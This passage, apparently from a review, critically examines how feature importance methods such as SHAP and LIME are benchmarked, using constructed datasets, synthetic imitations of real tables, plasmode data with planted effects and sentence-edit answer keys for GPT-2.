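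Noise affected Tree Interpreter most. Correlation raised SHAP's scores for the second XOR feature and made them less stable. LIME and the local surrogate changed least, but this is little reason to prefer them, because they gave the two features similar scores even under the NOT rule, where the second is irrelevant. Ayad and colleagues advise against LIME and the local surrogate when a dataset may contain irrelevant features, and against Tree Interpreter when the data are very noisy.

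The reference scores are open to question. Under the NOT rule, the unused feature gets a score equal to its correlation with the used one, which matches none of the main definitions above. When there is noise, the scores are multiplied by the share of flipped labels, so each XOR feature gets 0.125 at 25% noise and 0.25 at 50%. But at 50% noise the label no longer depends on the features, so the correct score is zero. These problems weaken the claims about accuracy, but not the finding that noise and correlation affect the methods differently.

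Correlation also changed the models. On the NOT data without noise, the decision tree gave all its impurity importance to the first feature at every correlation. A random forest was just as accurate but gave the second feature 16% at a correlation of 0, 39% at 0.9 and 51% at 1. A benchmark result can therefore depend on the type of model as well as the data.

Ayad and colleagues also ran the six methods on four public datasets with 11 to 35 features. These datasets have no reference scores, but the methods can still be compared on stability, meaning how little an explanation changes between similar records. Lower numbers mean more stable explanations.

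| Method | XOR | NOT | Income | Credit risk | Heart disease | Cervical cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local surrogate | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.46 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| Tree Interpreter | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.42 |

The local surrogate was the most stable method on the constructed data but the least stable on the cancer data, so the constructed results would have been a poor guide to choosing a stable method for the cancer data. LIME was the least stable on the constructed data and the most stable on the credit data, although the differences on the credit data were small. The rankings may have changed partly because the models for the real datasets were tuned random forests. Stability also doesn't show that a method is correct, since a method that always returned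 the same scores would be perfectly stable.

### Artificial data that imitate a real table

One way to make artificial data more like real data is to fit it to a real dataset. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) introduced a software library for this, XAI-Bench, in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*. One example starts from 4,898 wines, each with 11 measured properties and a quality rating. They calculated the correlations between the properties and drew artificial wines from a Gaussian distribution with the same correlations. Each artificial wine got its rating from the most similar real ones. Because the distribution of the artificial wines is known, the library can calculate a trained model's conditional Shapley values.

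Liu and colleagues checked how well the artificial wines imitated real ones by training the same three types of model on each and explaining the models' predictions for the same real wines. The mean squared difference between the two sets of explanations was at most 0.052 for every method, compared with 1.99 for random scores. They concluded that the artificial wines are a good substitute.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The figure of 1.99 reflects the scale of the random scores, because two independent draws from a standard normal distribution have an expected squared difference of 2. A difference of 0.05 could be negligible or as large as the scores themselves. The closest match, below 0.001, came from L2X, a method based on mutual information. Its scores sum to 1 over 11 features, so they average only 0.09 and cannot differ by much. On the artificial wines, L2X's scores were slightly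 negatively correlated with the true Shapley values.

The check also doesn't show that the methods would rank in the same order on real and artificial wines, because Liu and colleagues compared each method's scores on one dataset with its scores on the other. Ranking the methods on the real wines would require the conditional distributions, which are unknown. But they did rank methods on a second artificial dataset, which imitates one on forest fires. The table compares two measures, the correlation with the true Shapley values and a version of the retraining test ROAR, and higher is better for both.

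| Method | Wine: Shapley | Wine: ROAR | Fires: Shapley | Fires: ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP with conditional estimates | 0.945 | 0.549 | – | – |
| SHAP | 0.825 | 0.780 | 0.870 | 0.615 |
| LIME | 0.745 | 0.738 | 0.779 | 0.616 |
| MAPLE | 0.685 | 0.818 | 0.804 | 0.696 |
| Random scores | 0.004 | 0.698 | 0.012 | 0.575 |

When Shapley values are the reference, MAPLE, which fits local linear models to similar records, ranks below LIME on the wine data and above it on the fire data. The choice of measure matters even more than the choice of dataset. The version of SHAP that Aas and colleagues designed for dependent features matched the Shapley values almost perfectly but did worse than random scores on the retraining test.

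The Gaussian imitation also preserves only the features' averages, spreads and pairwise correlations. It loses skewness, natural limits such as zero, and any curved relationship between two features. Liu and colleagues measured how far the distributions of real and artificial features differ on a scale from 0 to 1, and considered an average of 0.20 a good fit. But they compared one feature at a time, so this average doesn't measure whether relationships between features were preserved. They acknowledge a trade-off between realism and known answers.

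Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, used three of the library's artificial datasets to test a network that produces its own explanations. On linear data, LIME and SHAP had correlations of 0.89 and 0.88 with the true Shapley values. On step-shaped data, LIME had the higher correlation, 0.82 compared with 0.67, but SHAP scored higher on another measure, faithfulness. On smooth nonlinear data, the correlations were only 0.13 for LIME and 0.09 for SHAP, barely above the 0.07 for random scores. Liu and colleagues had reported 0.71 for LIME and 0.81 for SHAP on the library's nonlinear data, with a different network. The reason for this gap is unclear.

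Hammer and colleagues also point out that the usual measures assess the order of the scores, not their size. They added a measure that compares scores with the model's local slopes. Their own network did much better on it, with an error of 0.13 on the step-shaped data, against 3.20 for LIME and 4.38 for SHAP. However, the network's training penalizes almost the same error, and SHAP isn't designed to estimate slopes.

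### Real records with a known effect

Other researchers keep the real records and change as little as possible. In *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*, Islam, Weber and colleagues started from 7.6 million records of European flights in 2019, with take-off delay as the outcome. They sorted the flights into six clusters, picked 300 from each, and made 100 slightly altered copies of every picked flight. They made random changes that averaged zero, and only to continuous features, so airports and system messages stayed realistic. They then gave each copy a random delay from its cluster's range.

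The procedure used by Islam and colleagues keeps much of the structure of the real features, but it assumes that each cluster represents one kind of behavior. It also seems to remove effects within a cluster. If the delay is random within the cluster's range, a storm that adds ten minutes to a real flight adds nothing to an artificial one unless it moves the flight to another cluster. The procedure doesn't provide correct importance scores either, so Islam and colleagues use scores from their own explanation method, which multiplies each feature's value by a global weight and rescales the products to add up to the prediction. A feature whose value is 0 therefore always scores 0. Comparing SHAP or LIME with these scores measures their agreement with another explanation method, not their accuracy.

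The "plasmode" approach keeps the structure of real data and adds an effect of known size. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this approach, although it tests audits of language models, not importance scores. Language models had answered questionnaires about 10,000 invented people who differed in six attributes, such as gender, religion and caste. The audits test whether two attributes interact, meaning that their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. For each person, the researchers took the overall average answer, added the separate effect of each attribute, and added back the unexplained remainder with a random sign. This preserved the separate effects and the amount of noise but removed every interaction. They then shifted the answers for a few chosen subgroups by a known amount.

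In data without any interactions, a common audit criterion flagged an average of 66.1 of the 738 subgroups, while the researchers' own test flagged an average of 0.09. Their test also found 84% of the interactions they planted. Such results depend on which interactions a researcher plants. For example, with a corrected significance test, the common criterion found 93% of large interactions that pushed a subgroup further in the direction of its separate effects, but only 35% of equally large ones at a right angle to that direction.

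Realistic details can also create effects that nobody planted. Questionnaire answers are whole numbers, so Rahul and colleagues rounded the artificial answers in one version of the test. In about three subgroups per dataset, rounding alone made the combined effect noticeably different from the sum of the separate effects. Their test then flagged an interaction in 20% of the datasets with no planted interactions, although some of these flags are arguably correct.

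Simulating an outcome from real features provides reliable answers for some definitions of feature importance but not for others. The leukemia experiment by Chen and colleagues, for example, used real gene activity and a simulated drug response. The coefficients of the rule that generated the response determine the interventional Shapley values, but the conditional Shapley values also depend on the joint distribution of the real gene activity, which is unknown.

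### Text edits as an answer key

With language models, researchers may not even know which features are relevant. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) examines GPT-2 Small, an early language model, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's internal activity into 32,768 features. The researchers trained a small classifier to predict the sentiment of movie reviews from these features, and used SHAP to explain the classifier.

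The answer key came from 100 pairs of sentences. In some pairs, one sentence is a copy of the other without the only word that expressed a sentiment. In others, one sentence is neutral and the other adds a positive or negative clause to it. A good method should give high scores to the internal features whose activity changed between the two sentences. The test uses the AUROC, the probability that a changed feature scores higher than an unchanged one. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5.

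| Measure | Word removed | Clause added |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of SHAP | 0.520 | 0.792 |
| AUROC of the classifier's weights | 0.503 | 0.610 |
| Correlation of SHAP with the effect of switching features off | 0.254 | 0.536 |
| Pairs in which GPT-2's output moved in the expected direction | 77% | 70% |

SHAP detected added sentiment fairly well but did little better than chance for removed sentiment. According to the paper, a deletion may change many features slightly, so that no single change is large enough to detect. A simpler reason may be that SHAP compares the edited sentence with average sentences, not with the original. Features that responded to the deleted word are probably inactive after the edit, as they are in most sentences, so their SHAP scores should be small. If so, the near-chance result is at least partly because the test measures changes from the original sentence, which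 SHAP is not defined to measure.

The researchers tried using the original sentence for comparison but rejected it because the scores would then be proportional to the changes in activity, making the test too easy. They chose the unchanged features at random because choosing those with the highest SHAP scores would have pushed the AUROC toward zero. Both decisions are sensible, but the result depends heavily on them.

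An answer key made by editing text is weaker than one derived from a rule. For XOR data, the correct score of ½ for each bit can be calculated from the Shapley definition. An edit guarantees only that something in the text changed. Researchers still have to measure which internal features changed, and a feature can change without affecting the output. The key also does not give the correct size of each feature's score. In 23% of the removals and 30% of the additions, the model's preference between the words "wonderful" and "awful" did not move in the expected direction. Another complication is that SHAP explained the classifier, while the researchers measured effects on GPT-2 itself. The study covers one model, one layer and one task, so the difference between additions and removals may not hold elsewhere.

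### What a failure or a pass is worth

Pries and colleagues write that their datasets can only provide counterexamples, not prove that a method has a property. This suggests that a simple test is informative mainly when a method fails it.

If real data share the cause of a method's failure on a constructed dataset, that failure is strong evidence that the method will fail on the real data too. Mutual information gives each XOR bit a score of zero when the bits are perfectly balanced, which may be rare in practice. But if each bit equals 1 with a probability of 0.6, one bit alone still provides only 0.03 bits of information about the outcome, out of almost 1. Scoring features one at a time by mutual information would therefore also fail on real data in which features matter mainly in combination.

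Other failures carry over only under particular conditions. Liu and colleagues found that the faithfulness of LIME's explanations dropped by as much as 90% when features had a correlation of 0.99. This matters for a table of repeated measurements on the same patients, but much less for one whose features are nearly independent. The failure with the five random digits matters for small tables with many distinct values, but not for a large table with three yes-or-no columns. Users need to know why a method failed before they can judge whether the failure is relevant to their data.

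A feature importance method can pass many tests on constructed datasets and still give wrong results on other data. The Berkelmans-Pries method passed all 18 of its inventors' tests, but with 1,000 records it assigns all the importance to five meaningless digits. The tests could not reveal this because none of them varied the number of records. Passing a test is stronger evidence that a method will work on real data when the test data resemble the real data in properties known to cause errors, such as sample size, noise and correlation. Liu and colleagues therefore advise users to build an artificial version of their own dataset and vary its correlations. Few users are likely to do this. Islam and colleagues cite a review in which 81% of papers that called a machine learning application explainable did not evaluate the quality of the explanations.
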